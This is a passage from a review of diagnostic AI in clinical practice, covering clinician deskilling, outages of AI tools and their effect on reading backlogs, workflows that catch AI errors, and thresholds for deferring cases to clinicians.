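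The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists come closest to a real test. Their detection without CADe was no worse after they had used it, but on average they performed their final-phase colonoscopies some 17 months after their first-phase ones. Trainees would normally hope to improve in that time, so the flat result might mean that they failed to learn. It might equally mean that they had little left to learn, as Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after the first 300 colonoscopies. We can't tell which explanation is right without similar trainees who never used CADe.

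### Whether anyone would miss the lost skills

Some health leaders accept that AI will erode certain skills but doubt that this is a reason to resist it. In a November 2026 discussion reported in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, compared AI with keyhole surgery. He had once worried that younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic methods would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, they no longer need to, because surgeons can now treat many of those complications with keyhole methods too.

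van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another letter about the Polish study, make a more guarded version of the argument. They prefer to speak of "skill reallocation". An endoscopist who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps might spend the attention on bringing more of the bowel into view, or on deciding which growths matter. In their opinion this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that people need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading.

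Chehade is surely right that medicine doesn't have to preserve every skill it has ever had. But his example worked out because surgeons became able to handle the failures of keyhole surgery with keyhole surgery itself, and because they still perform the operations themselves. When a diagnostic program goes down, the clinic has no better version to turn to and must rely on whatever its clinicians can do. Eric Poon of Duke Health, speaking at the same event, said that "everybody is uncomfortable" when the AI is not there, and asked which skills doctors need to retain.

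Lost skill probably does more harm through unnoticed AI errors than through outages. In the invented clinic described earlier, the fall in unassisted accuracy from 0.80 to 0.74 led to six fewer correct diagnoses per 10,000 cases because of outages. Now suppose that the clinicians also became worse at noticing the AI's mistakes, so that their accuracy on cases where it is wrong fell by the same six points, from 0.50 to 0.44. If the AI is wrong on 5% of cases, that means another 30 fewer correct diagnoses per 10,000. On these figures, five-sixths of the harm from lost skill occurs while the tool is running, and preventing outages would not avoid it.

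Clinicians can safely lose a skill if the work can wait until the tool is available again and something other than the clinician catches the tool's errors. Screening colonoscopies can often wait, because most patients can come back next week, but only the endoscopist can catch a polyp that the software misses. A head scan that may show bleeding can't wait for the tool to come back.

A second, independent program might one day provide both the backup and the check, which would be the closest parallel to what happened in surgery. Its value would depend on how often the two programs erred on the same patients. One new X-ray machine caused trouble for two unrelated mammography models, so shared errors may not be rare.

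### A trial that could settle it

The existing studies compare the same endoscopists at different times, so they cannot separate the effect of the software from everything else that changed. A better trial would randomise endoscopists to work with or without CADe for at least a year. Both groups would then work without it for several months, at the same centres and with randomly allocated patients. Season and case mix would affect both groups equally, so any difference in unassisted detection would be due to earlier use of CADe.

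Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each endoscopist would spend one period with the software and another without it. That design works well for studying a lapse of vigilance that soon passes, but a lasting loss of skill would carry over from the first period into the second and bias the comparison. Assigning endoscopists to separate groups would be safer for studying lasting loss.

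The time course would help to distinguish a lapse in vigilance from lost skill. If the exposed group did worse in the first week without CADe but caught up by the third month, the cause was probably vigilance, while a gap that remained would suggest lost skill. The researchers should also record withdrawal times and have everyone watch the same videos of colonoscopies with known polyps while a camera tracks their eyes. Using the same videos would remove differences between patients.

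Such a trial would need about 3,400 unassisted colonoscopies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the ADR from 28.4% to 25.4%. It would need more to account for the wide differences between endoscopists. Among the experienced Norwegians, starting rates ranged from 12% to 37%. The Veterans hospitals already have much of what is needed, since the sites that received the device were chosen at random. If enough of the control sites still lack it, switching it off for a few months at the equipped sites would give a direct comparison.

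For trainees, the trial would take years. It would assign some to learn with CADe from the start and others to learn without it until they reached a set standard. It would then test everyone without CADe after the same number of procedures. The trial would have to begin with each trainee's first colonoscopy, whereas even the least experienced of the Norwegians had performed 100 before the study began.

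## What happens when the AI is unavailable?

An outage is any period in which clinicians cannot use the AI. Most outages come without warning, unlike studies in which researchers choose when to switch off a diagnostic tool and the staff know about it. How long an outage lasts depends largely on its cause.

### Causes and how long they last

Ordinary faults in a hospital's own systems are probably the most common reason diagnostic AI becomes unavailable. HealthExec describes a study that logged 117 unplanned failures of one radiology IT system in a year. Half were over within 3.5 hours, but 30% lasted more than 12. Software faults caused 87% of the failures, and only 3% of the failures severely disrupted the radiologists' work.

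Many AI tools run on a vendor's servers, so they also stop if the internet connection or the vendor's service fails. AdvaMed's *Medical Imaging Device Cybersecurity*, a paper from an American trade association for device makers, says that most scanners can still take and display images without the internet, but cloud-based AI and reporting may not work.

Outages caused by cyberattacks usually last much longer because the hospital has to rebuild its systems and check that they are clean. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* cites an average outage of more than 24 days when an attack forces a hospital to work without its computers. After an attack on Ireland's health service, staff had no consistent access to the imaging archive for four months and carried scans on CDs instead, according to *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy*.

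A safety problem can also take a tool out of use. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recalls involving 60 of the 950 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared. Manufacturers attributed 109 recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delayed or lost function. When the study ended, 108 recalls were still open, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years. These figures don't measure downtime, since a recalled device may stay in use while the manufacturer corrects it.

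Some software is withdrawn for regulatory reasons rather than because of a fault. In December 2025, Siemens issued a recall to remove three brain-scan applications from certain CT scanners because the applications lacked FDA clearance, according to an FDA report reproduced on It's Recalled. The applications were diagnostic software, but not necessarily AI.

A developer can also withdraw a general-purpose language model. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals from using the model, and that Anthropic suspended it for everyone because it couldn't verify users' nationality in real time. Willison (2026), who was calling the model once a minute that evening, got a normal reply to one call and an error message to the next.

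Access returned on 1 July, after about 18 days. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce between the company and the government. Customers who used the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer. Anthropic mentions no clinics in its account, and few could have come to rely on a model that was three days old when it was suspended. But the suspension also cut off American users, whom the order did not target, and a clinic using such a model would have had no notice.

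A diagnostic AI tool becomes permanently unavailable when its vendor retires the model or goes out of business. A vendor that retires a model usually gives notice and offers a successor, so the clinic may lose no working time, but the successor will make different errors. If the vendor goes out of business, a cloud tool stops working when its servers are shut down. A program installed on the hospital's own computers may keep running for a while, but without updates or support.

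### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

The best measurements of a vendor's mistake spreading through hospitals come from the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, which did not involve AI. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty update to millions of Windows computers. Those that installed it crashed, and technicians had to repair each one in person.

Tully, Rao and colleagues were already probing hospital networks over the internet to detect ransomware attacks, so they could compare the day of the CrowdStrike outage with the two weeks before it. They detected disruption at 759 (34%) of 2,232 American hospitals that used Epic's health records (*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, 2025).

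The researchers then examined 1,098 disrupted services to find out what each one did. They classed 239 (22%) as patient-facing, including systems for viewing scans, reading patients' records and monitoring babies during labour. More than half were either irrelevant to patient care, such as donation pages, or impossible to identify. Some of the unidentified services may also have been patient-facing.

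Most of the disruption was short. According to the paper, 321 services (58.1%) recovered within six hours and 43 (7.8%) were down for more than 48 hours. These figures probably describe hospitals rather than services, because the percentages fit the 553 hospitals where the researchers detected disruption by scanning internet addresses, not the total of 1,098 services. A second method, which queried the interfaces that hospitals use to share records, gave a median downtime of 5.1 hours across 52 healthcare organisations.

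Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* (2025) reports that CrowdStrike dismissed the analysis as "junk science" because the researchers had not checked with hospitals whether they ran its software or had really been down. This is a fair objection to the figure of 759, since a server can stop answering outside queries for other reasons. But the researchers recorded 128 failures of the record-sharing interfaces on 19 July, compared with an average of six a day beforehand, an increase that coincidence can hardly explain.

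The study did not measure what happened to patients. The American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024), an advisory issued on the day of the outage, reported that some hospitals noticed little or no effect, while others delayed, diverted or cancelled procedures.

### A cyberattack on London's laboratories

An attack on Synnovis, which runs laboratories for hospitals and general practitioners in south-east London, provides better evidence of harm to patients. On 3 June 2024 criminals disabled its systems with ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The two most affected hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack*. The trusts could also no longer match donated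 blood to individual patients, so they had to use type O blood, which suits almost anyone. *Update on cyber incident* (2024) reports that most laboratory services were back to normal by late August, but that NHS England did not expect blood transfusion to recover until early autumn.

One patient died unexpectedly during the attack. The BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* reports that King's College Hospital found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result. The Health Service Journal linked nearly 600 patient-care incidents to the attack, about 170 of which involved some harm, according to BOOM's *UK Hospital Cyberattack Leads To Patient Death And Major Service Disruption*.

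Another attack disabled every computer system in a teaching hospital. *When all computers shut down* reports that surgery, emergency visits and inpatient numbers fell sharply in the first week, while births, heart catheterisations and outpatient visits did not. Clinical activity rose by 30% when the records and laboratory systems came back, and by 50% when the imaging archive did. Some of that recovery might have happened anyway as staff got used to working on paper.

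The CrowdStrike and Synnovis incidents and the hospital shutdown were all general IT failures, in which clinicians lost far more than an AI tool. Losing only the AI for the same length of time would probably do much less harm, because a radiologist can still read an X-ray without AI, whereas nobody can measure a patient's potassium without a laboratory.

### When only the AI stops

There is very little direct evidence about outages of diagnostic AI alone. The clearest case comes from *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested software that marks broken ribs on emergency X-rays at a hospital in Taipei. A graphics processor failed, and the tool was off for 14 days of the 93-day study. About 3,600 of the 23,251 examinations went without immediate analysis. No patient's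 care changed, because clinicians never saw the software's output.

If the emergency doctors had been using the tool, they would mainly have lost time during the two-week outage. The software analysed an image in about 11 seconds, while the median radiologist's report took 3.3 hours. Over the whole study, it flagged 431 patients' examinations correctly as showing broken ribs and 1,357 wrongly. At those rates, two weeks without it would have left about 65 people with broken ribs waiting for the radiologist's report and spared the doctors about 200 false alarms. The repair may have taken longer than usual because no clinician was waiting for the tool.

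Nobody seems to have measured diagnostic accuracy during an unplanned outage of a tool that clinicians relied on. The nearest thing to evidence is the planned removal of polyp-detection software from Norwegian clinics, after which endoscopists did about as well as they had before using it.

### Loss of accuracy and loss of capacity

During an outage, accuracy falls to what clinicians can achieve alone. If the AI had made them faster, they also diagnose fewer cases per hour. Accuracy recovers when the tool returns, but the cases they could not get to are still waiting.

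One radiologist's reported times give an idea of the size of this problem. According to Mint, Samir Abboud, chief of emergency radiology at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, could finish an X-ray report in as little as 75 seconds on his own and in about 45 seconds when he had an AI draft to check. At those speeds, a radiologist can complete 48 reports an hour without AI and 80 with it.

Suppose that 72 X-rays an hour arrive at a reading desk where one radiologist is always on duty. The radiologist can read 80 an hour with AI but only 48 without it, so a five-hour outage, about the median length in the CrowdStrike failure, leaves 120 X-rays unread. Once the AI returns, the radiologist can read only eight more an hour than arrive, so clearing the backlog takes 15 hours.

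The outage therefore delays reports for 20 hours, during which 1,440 X-rays arrive. If the radiologists read them in the order they arrive, each report comes an average of 50 minutes later than usual. This delay occurs even if the radiologists have lost no skill and every report is correct.

In general,

backlog = hours of outage × (arrivals per hour − unassisted capacity),

time to clear it = backlog / (assisted capacity − arrivals per hour).

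The result depends heavily on how closely the clinic has matched its staffing to the AI-assisted reading speed. The table uses the same two reading speeds and a five-hour outage.

| X-rays arriving per hour | Unread when the AI returns | Time to clear them |
|---|---|---|
| 48 or fewer | 0 | none |
| 56 | 40 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 64 | 80 | 5 hours |
| 72 | 120 | 15 hours |
| 76 | 140 | 35 hours |

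Raising arrivals from 72 to 76 an hour adds only 20 X-rays to the backlog but more than doubles the time to clear it, because the desk has almost no spare capacity. A clinic with enough radiologists to keep up without the tool would have no backlog, but it would give up most of the savings from buying the tool.

Abboud's times are far from typical. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025), a Northwestern study that he co-authored, found an average efficiency gain of 15.5% over 11,980 AI-assisted reports. If that means 15.5% less time per report, a radiologist who takes 75 seconds alone would take about 63 with AI, and could complete 57 reports an hour. If X-rays arrived at 90% of that rate, as in the example, a five-hour outage would leave only about 16 unread, and the radiologist would clear them in under three hours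 once the AI was back.

Some radiologists work no faster with AI, and a department staffed by them would lose no capacity in an outage. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, AI drafts cut one radiologist's writing time by 27% and another's by 11%, while a third was 9% slower with the drafts. The 11% and 9% differences could be due to chance.

The effect of an outage also depends on the time of day. Demand for chest X-rays at the Taipei hospital peaked between 8 am and 4 pm and was lowest from midnight to 7 am. In a department with a similar pattern, an outage that began at 8 am would be much worse than in the example, which assumes a constant rate. The department could catch up overnight if it had radiologists on duty.

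At least one hospital has bought AI partly to avoid adding staff. *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use* (Jul, Dybdahl and colleagues, 2026) examines a fracture-detection program at two Danish emergency departments, where one on-call radiologist reports only urgent findings in the evenings and at weekends. The radiology departments paid for the program so that emergency staff could make a faster and more accurate first assessment without more radiologists on call. An outage there would probably do little damage, because specialists review the X-rays at weekday conferences, and the number of patients whose treatment they changed did not differ significantly before and after the program arrived.

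A backlog can also make diagnosis less accurate. Radiologists who see 120 X-rays waiting may hurry, and if they try to read as fast without the AI as they did with it, they will probably miss more. A department can limit the danger by reading the most urgent cases first, but that is harder if it relied on the same AI to sort cases by urgency.

A general IT failure creates extra work that an AI outage alone usually would not. When ransomware hit a hospital in the Cleveland Clinic's network in 2020, its radiologists wrote reports on paper and viewed images on the scanners' own screens. Afterwards, staff had to send the images to the archive by hand and dictate the reports again, according to *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*. When only the AI is down, radiologists' reports still go straight into the patient's record.

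### Late results and missing alerts

An AI tool can also be partly unavailable when its results arrive late. At the Danish hospital, the fracture program's result appeared an average of eight minutes after the X-ray, and sometimes took 23. Clinicians who already had the image open had to close and reopen it to see the result. In a survey of 56 clinicians, late results were the most common reason for not using the program, given by 21. Jul and colleagues point out that by the time a result arrived, staff might already have made a decision or asked a senior colleague.

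*A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes a faster system, which returned results in 2.8 minutes on average and within five minutes 94.9% of the time. About 50 in every 1,000 results took longer than five minutes. That delay hardly matters for a routine scan, which the radiologist may not open for hours, but a clinician treating a suspected stroke can't wait.

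A late AI result can still catch an error. Mint reports that an AI review of a million scans at Northwestern picked out 70 that people had not flagged, and doctors decided that five of those needed more follow-up. The yield was tiny, but those five patients could still benefit. A speaker quoted by Antonopoulos in the Radiological Society of North America's bulletin therefore went too far in calling even the best AI "worthless" if it is not on time.

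A missing alert is more dangerous than a late one, because a clinician may take the lack of an alert as a negative result. Stroke software searches brain scans for a blocked large artery and alerts the stroke team if it finds one. The FDA's letter to healthcare providers, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, warns that these programs may not cover every artery in the brain. *U.S. FDA Warns Not to Diagnose Using Stroke Triage Software* reports that the agency told physicians to still read the scans that the software has not flagged. Fierce Biotech's *FDA says stroke-spotting AI hasn't replaced doctors yet* reports that the agency had seen signs that some providers were not using the programs as intended, and that it warned that treating lower-priority scans as clear could lead to missed diagnoses, injuries and deaths.

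A scan may lack an alert because the software never analysed it. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* gives technical failure rates of 1.9% to 5.2% for programs that look for bleeding in the brain, although figures pooled from different hospitals are only a rough guide. Suppose that 1,000 patients have a bleed, and the program fails to process 3% of their scans and detects 90% of the bleeds on the rest. There would be no alert for 127 patients, 30 because their scans weren't processed and 97 because the program missed the bleed. A validation study that counted only processed scans would leave out those 30, about a quarter of the total. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* also lists lost scans, and scans sent to multiple patients, among the software problems behind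 recalls.

The worst case is a complete outage that nobody notices, because clinicians may assume the software has checked every unmarked image. In the Nottingham study, readers found far fewer of the cancers the software left unmarked when they used it than when they read alone. Those cancers were difficult to find, and readers would presumably find more of the obvious ones, but an unnoticed outage would leave every cancer unmarked.

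How long such an outage can go unnoticed depends on the tool. If a report-drafting program fails, the radiologist sees an empty page at once. If a mammography program normally marks one film in ten, a run of 30 unmarked films will occur by chance only about 4% of the time, so an attentive reader should soon become suspicious. A stroke program that averages one alert a day will send none on 37% of days even when it is working. Three days without an alert would be about as unlikely by chance as 30 unmarked films.

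Software can make it clear whether the AI found nothing or has not yet produced a result. The Danish program adds a copy of each X-ray to the end of the series, with the program maker's name in the corner and a red box around any suspected fracture. A copy without a box means the program found nothing, and a missing copy means there is no result yet. This helps only if clinicians know what to look for and scroll to the end of the series.

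### Many hospitals, one supplier

A hospital that falls behind can usually send some of its work to a neighbour, unless the neighbour has the same problem. Suppose four hospitals each have a reading desk like the one described above. If the AI fails at one of them, that desk falls behind by 24 X-rays an hour, and the other three can each read eight extra X-rays an hour, which is just enough to cover the shortfall. If all four use the same AI vendor and the vendor's service fails, every desk falls behind by 24 an hour and none can help the others. After five hours they have 480 unread X-rays between them.

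Healthcare suppliers often serve many hospitals. The attack on Synnovis led to a review of harm across three groups of hospitals, primary care in six boroughs and two mental health trusts, according to HSJ. Aidoc's AI software for reading scans is in more than 1,000 medical centres, according to Medtech Insight's *Self-Driving Car Pioneer David Stavens’ Company Earns First 510(k)*. *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* notes that Scotland has a single provider for the archive where hospitals store their scans. A fault there could cut off several AI tools at once, whoever made them.

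An outage can affect hospitals that do not use the failed system. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* links an attack on one health system to disruption at nearby emergency departments. To share the patient load, hospitals would need to know which neighbours are still working, but Tully and colleagues knew of no American organisation that could track this in near real time.

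Buying from different vendors helps only if their products don't depend on the same underlying service. Two competing diagnostic assistants may run in the same company's cloud or use the same language model. Any product that relied solely on Fable 5 would have stopped working for all its customers on the evening of 12 June, and a hospital's backup product might have failed too because it used the same model.

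## Which ways of working catch the AI's errors?

A hospital that installs a diagnostic program must decide when clinicians see its output and which cases they still read themselves. These decisions determine whether anyone can notice its mistakes and how much work returns to staff when the program is unavailable. The table compares five arrangements, which many clinics combine.

| Arrangement | Who can catch a miss | Who can catch a false alarm | What stops if the AI does |
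|---|---|---|---|
| AI checks after the clinician's own reading | The clinician, who has already read the case without help | Whoever reviews the AI's flag | The extra check |
| Clinician sees the AI's marks while reading | The clinician, by searching the unmarked parts of the image | The clinician, by looking at the mark | The marks |
| AI sorts the worklist | The clinician, but only when the case's turn comes | The clinician who opens the case | The sorting, so urgent cases wait their turn |
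| AI clears normal cases unread | Nobody, unless the clinic re-reads a sample | The clinician who reads the cases the AI did not clear | The clearing, so clinicians must read everything |
| AI replaces one of two readers | The remaining reader | The remaining reader, or an arbiter who settles disagreements | One of the two readings |

An AI's false alarm is easy to catch only if someone who can recognise the error sees it first. In ERR News' *Doctors*, Martin Reim, a radiologist at Tartu University Hospital in Estonia, gives the example of an AI program that draws a box around a normal structure on an emergency X-ray. If the image reaches the national image bank before a radiologist has checked it, an emergency doctor may see the box and put a healthy limb in plaster.

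When AI sorts the worklist, the harm from a miss depends on how long the patient can safely wait. ICT&health's *AI triage tool reduces waiting times for breast cancer diagnosis* (2026) describes a Californian study in which software picked out the women at highest risk after screening so they could have further imaging and biopsies sooner. A woman whose cancer scored too low would wait about as long as everyone did before, but a wait that long would harm a patient with a stroke.

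Clinicians can also use AI differently under the same official arrangement. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used polyp-detection software. Early-career endoscopists tended to respond to every alert. Mid-career endoscopists mostly searched for polyps themselves and kept the software as a safety net, while most late-career endoscopists found it distracting and stopped using it. Switching the software off avoids its errors and outages but also gives up its help. The interviews can't establish how common each habit is, and nobody tested these endoscopists on wrong output, so it is unknown which habit catches the most errors.

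### AI as a late check

At Grampian, a Scottish breast screening service, an X-ray upgrade had roughly tripled the recall rate of an AI program called Mia. The service later used a newer version of Mia as a check after clinicians had made their decision. De Vries, Lip and colleagues followed 10,889 women there in 2023 (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, 2026). Two people read every mammogram without seeing Mia's output. Clinicians saw it only if they had decided not to recall a woman and Mia had flagged her for recall.

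Mia's results differed from the ordinary readings in 1,345 cases. Reviewers recalled 55 of those women, and 11 of them had cancer. The ordinary readings had found cancer in 106 other women. Most reviews took 30 seconds or less. For just over half of the flags they dismissed, reviewers saw no notable change since the woman's previous mammogram. The extra check increased the reading workload by 6% and recalls by 11%.

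This arrangement still works well when the AI misses a cancer, because both readers have already judged the images without it. It also works well during an outage. In Grampian, an old coding error kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching Mia. These women still had the usual two readings, which found about 10 cancers per 1,000 women, the same as among the other women. At the rate seen in the study, the service lost the chance to find four or five more cancers.

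Reviewers who dismiss the AI's false alarms can also dismiss its correct ones. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used the records of 50,000 British women with long-term follow-up and replaced the second reader with AI. Twenty-two human readers then settled the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration. They overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but also some of its recalls of women whose cancers were found before or at the next screening. Some of the 1,290 flags that Grampian's reviewers dismissed may also have been correct, but the women's three-year follow-up was not complete when the results were published.

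In Sweden, the ScreenTrustCAD study used AI in a similar way. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that two radiologists read without seeing the AI's results, and that any examination with an AI risk score above a preset threshold went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Three readings did better than the usual two.

### Saving readings: the Swedish trial

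A late check adds work, but many hospitals buy AI to reduce it. Reducing work usually means that fewer people look at each case, so fewer can catch a mistake. MASAI, the Swedish trial described earlier, is the biggest test of such an arrangement. The AI program, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score. Two radiologists read the high-risk examinations and one read the rest, with the program's marks as support.

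*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 61,248 readings for the 53,043 women in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 for the 52,872 women who had standard double reading. At least 84% of the women in the AI group had their mammograms read by only one person. Screening with AI still found more cancers (338, compared with 262 without it), and it recalled almost the same number of women who turned out not to have cancer (772, compared with 765).

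The trial's final results concern interval cancers, those that surface after a normal screening result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports slightly fewer of them with AI, at 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers wanted to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they only just did. The published rates work out to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, or 11 fewer with AI, although screening with AI had found 76 more cancers. Without AI, most of those extra cancers would therefore probably have surfaced more than two years after screening, or possibly never.

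MASAI is good evidence that one radiologist with a working program can do at least as well as two without it. But its overall total does not show how often the lone radiologist found a cancer that the program had scored as low risk. A wrong low score could both remove the second reader and mislead the remaining one by suggesting that the film is clear.

The trial also did not test what happens when the AI stops working. A service staffed for the AI group's workload would have to do about 80% more readings to return to standard double reading. It could postpone some appointments, or read each mammogram once without AI and miss more cancers.

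Other studies of AI as a replacement reader have had similar results. De Vries and colleagues report that one radiologist plus AI in ScreenTrustCAD found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader with Google's system and estimated that this would find 17.7% more cancers and reduce reading time by 32%.

The Grampian team simulated a more cautious version where Mia replaced the second reader only when it agreed with the first reader not to recall a woman. A second person read every other case. This would have cut the workload by 37% and still found every cancer that routine screening found. However, the simulation reused decisions that people made under the old routine, and first readers may become more or less careful when they know that software will do the second reading.

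### Whether the clinician should answer first

In the late check, clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The alternative is to show them the AI's answer first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders among 70 American physicians, who worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up for diagnosis. In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's assessment before giving their own. In the other, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary references, then gave the AI the case and their answers, and could revise after seeing its response.

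Physicians who consulted the AI first scored 85%, and those who consulted it after writing their own answers scored 82%. The second group's answers before consulting the AI scored 75% and served as the baseline. Those physicians knew they would get the AI's help, so they may not have tried their hardest, but physicians without AI scored about the same in the earlier GPT-4 trial, which used the same cases.

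The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which would matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). Answering first also added about a minute to cases that took ten or eleven minutes, or a minute and a half when physicians who did not follow the instructions were excluded.

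The AI alone scored 87%, and the researchers planted no errors in its advice, which may be why these results seem to favour showing the AI's answer first. When advice is that good, physicians will usually score higher with the order that makes them follow it more closely, but following it that closely does harm when the advice is wrong.

Whether physicians do better seeing the AI's answer before or after giving their own can depend on how often the AI is wrong. In an invented example, physicians who see the AI's answer first diagnose correctly 92% of the time when the AI is right and 40% when it is wrong, while physicians who answer first do so 88% and 55% of the time. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, seeing its answer first gives 86.8% correct diagnoses overall and answering first gives 84.7%. If the AI is wrong in 30% of cases, seeing its answer first gives 76.4% and answering first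 gives 78.1%. No trial described here has compared the two orders on cases where the AI was wrong.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's gives only partial protection against wrong advice. In the skin-lesion pilot and the ear study described earlier, clinicians recorded their diagnoses first, and some still abandoned correct ones when the AI was wrong. After physicians consulted the AI in Everett and colleagues' trial, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases (about 8%) and rose in 52.

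Answering first can also bias the AI's assessment. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them, but only 3% of the time when it had not. The researchers had told the AI to ignore the physician's answers when making its own assessment. The AI could therefore repeat a physician's wrong diagnosis, and the repetition would look like independent support.

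The remedy is for the physician to record an answer that stays hidden from the program until the program has finished its own. This should be simple for software that reads only images. It is much harder in a colonoscopy, where the endoscopist would have to inspect the bowel once without the program's marks and again with them.

Having clinicians record their diagnosis before seeing the AI's also gives the clinic a regular supply of unassisted diagnoses, which it can use to check both the model and its own staff.

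### How deferral works

A program can also defer some cases, withholding its answer and passing them to a clinician. Arrangements in which AI clears normal cases without a clinician reading them depend on deferral. Vara (2026), which sells mammography software, describes a system that automatically handles the examinations on which its confidence is highest and refers the difficult ones to a radiologist.

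Such a program should first check whether each examination resembles those on which the developers and the clinic tested it. If the images come from an unknown scanner, for instance, the program should send the case to a clinician. If the examination passes this check, the program calculates a confidence score, such as a 99.9% probability that the examination is normal. This score is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that about one in 1,000 examinations with that score contains cancer. The program clears the examination if the score reaches a threshold and otherwise defers to a clinician.

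The clinic should choose the threshold using its own past cases with known outcomes. Suppose it tries three thresholds on 10,000 past examinations, 60 of which contained cancer.

| Confidence required to clear an examination | Cleared unread | Cancers among those cleared | Left for radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.95% | 3,000 | 1 | 7,000 |
| 99.9% | 6,000 | 3 | 4,000 |
| 99.5% | 8,000 | 8 | 2,000 |

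Lowering the requirement from 99.95% to 99.9% saves 3,000 readings and leaves two more cancers unread, or one for every 1,500 readings saved. Lowering it further to 99.5% saves only 2,000 more readings and leaves another five cancers unread, or one for every 400 readings saved. At 59 seconds per reading, the average that de Vries and colleagues cite, those 2,000 readings would take about 33 hours.

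Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the radiologists do with the time. They would have missed some of those five cancers themselves.

Studies have set their thresholds in different ways. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, lists one simulation whose threshold was set to clear about half of all examinations. ScreenTrustCAD used a score fixed in advance on examinations from elsewhere. A threshold set to clear half of examinations could clear many more cancers at one hospital than at another, so the clinic still has to count the cancers cleared.

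A small local test can't do this reliably. If a clinic checks 1,000 examinations that the program would have cleared and finds no cancers, the true rate could still be as high as three per 1,000 (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). That is half the rate among all the women in the example. To lower that limit to 0.5 per 1,000, the clinic would need to find no cancers among about 6,000 cleared examinations.

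### Why confidence scores fail when conditions change

A confidence score measures how strongly the features of a case point to one answer according to the patterns the model learnt, not whether those patterns still hold. After a distribution shift, a model can be just as confident as before but wrong much more often, so it may keep cases that it should pass to a clinician.

Suppose the clinic in the example requires 99.9% confidence and then buys a scanner on which some tumours look fainter. Six more cancers in every 10,000 examinations now score as normal. The program clears 6,006 examinations instead of 6,000, which hardly changes the radiologists' workload, but the number of cancers they don't see triples from three to nine.

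The check for unfamiliar inputs is supposed to prevent this. In the Grampian study, Mia did not read 10.4% of examinations because they fell outside its intended use. A simple list of approved scanners and software versions would stop the program in the example as soon as the new machine arrived, but deferring every case from that machine would amount to an outage for the radiologists. More sophisticated checks compare new images with earlier ones, but they can still pass an ordinary-looking case that the model misreads.

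Clinics may also struggle to keep thresholds up to date. Mia's vendor recommended recalibration before the Grampian study began, but the service lacked the time and the necessary approvals, so it used older thresholds from the same site. The service also put off changes to its X-ray machines until the study ended, which a clinic can't do indefinitely.

Language models pose a further problem because their stated confidence is often unreliable. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) argues that current models cannot reliably express uncertainty and tend to give fluent, confident answers by default. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung et al., 2026) tested stated confidence in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. When the players and an AI disagreed, the AI's confidence was little better than chance at predicting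 who was right. Questions on which people and AI disagree are presumably harder than average, but a clinician would most want a reliable confidence score for those questions.

### Thresholds, pauses, planted errors and second models

A clinic can add other safeguards to any of these arrangements. Researchers have tested more sensitive thresholds on patients' mammograms, using errors the AI actually made. The evidence here on forced pauses, planted errors and second models comes from outside medicine, and only the quiz tournament recorded what people did when an AI gave them a wrong answer.

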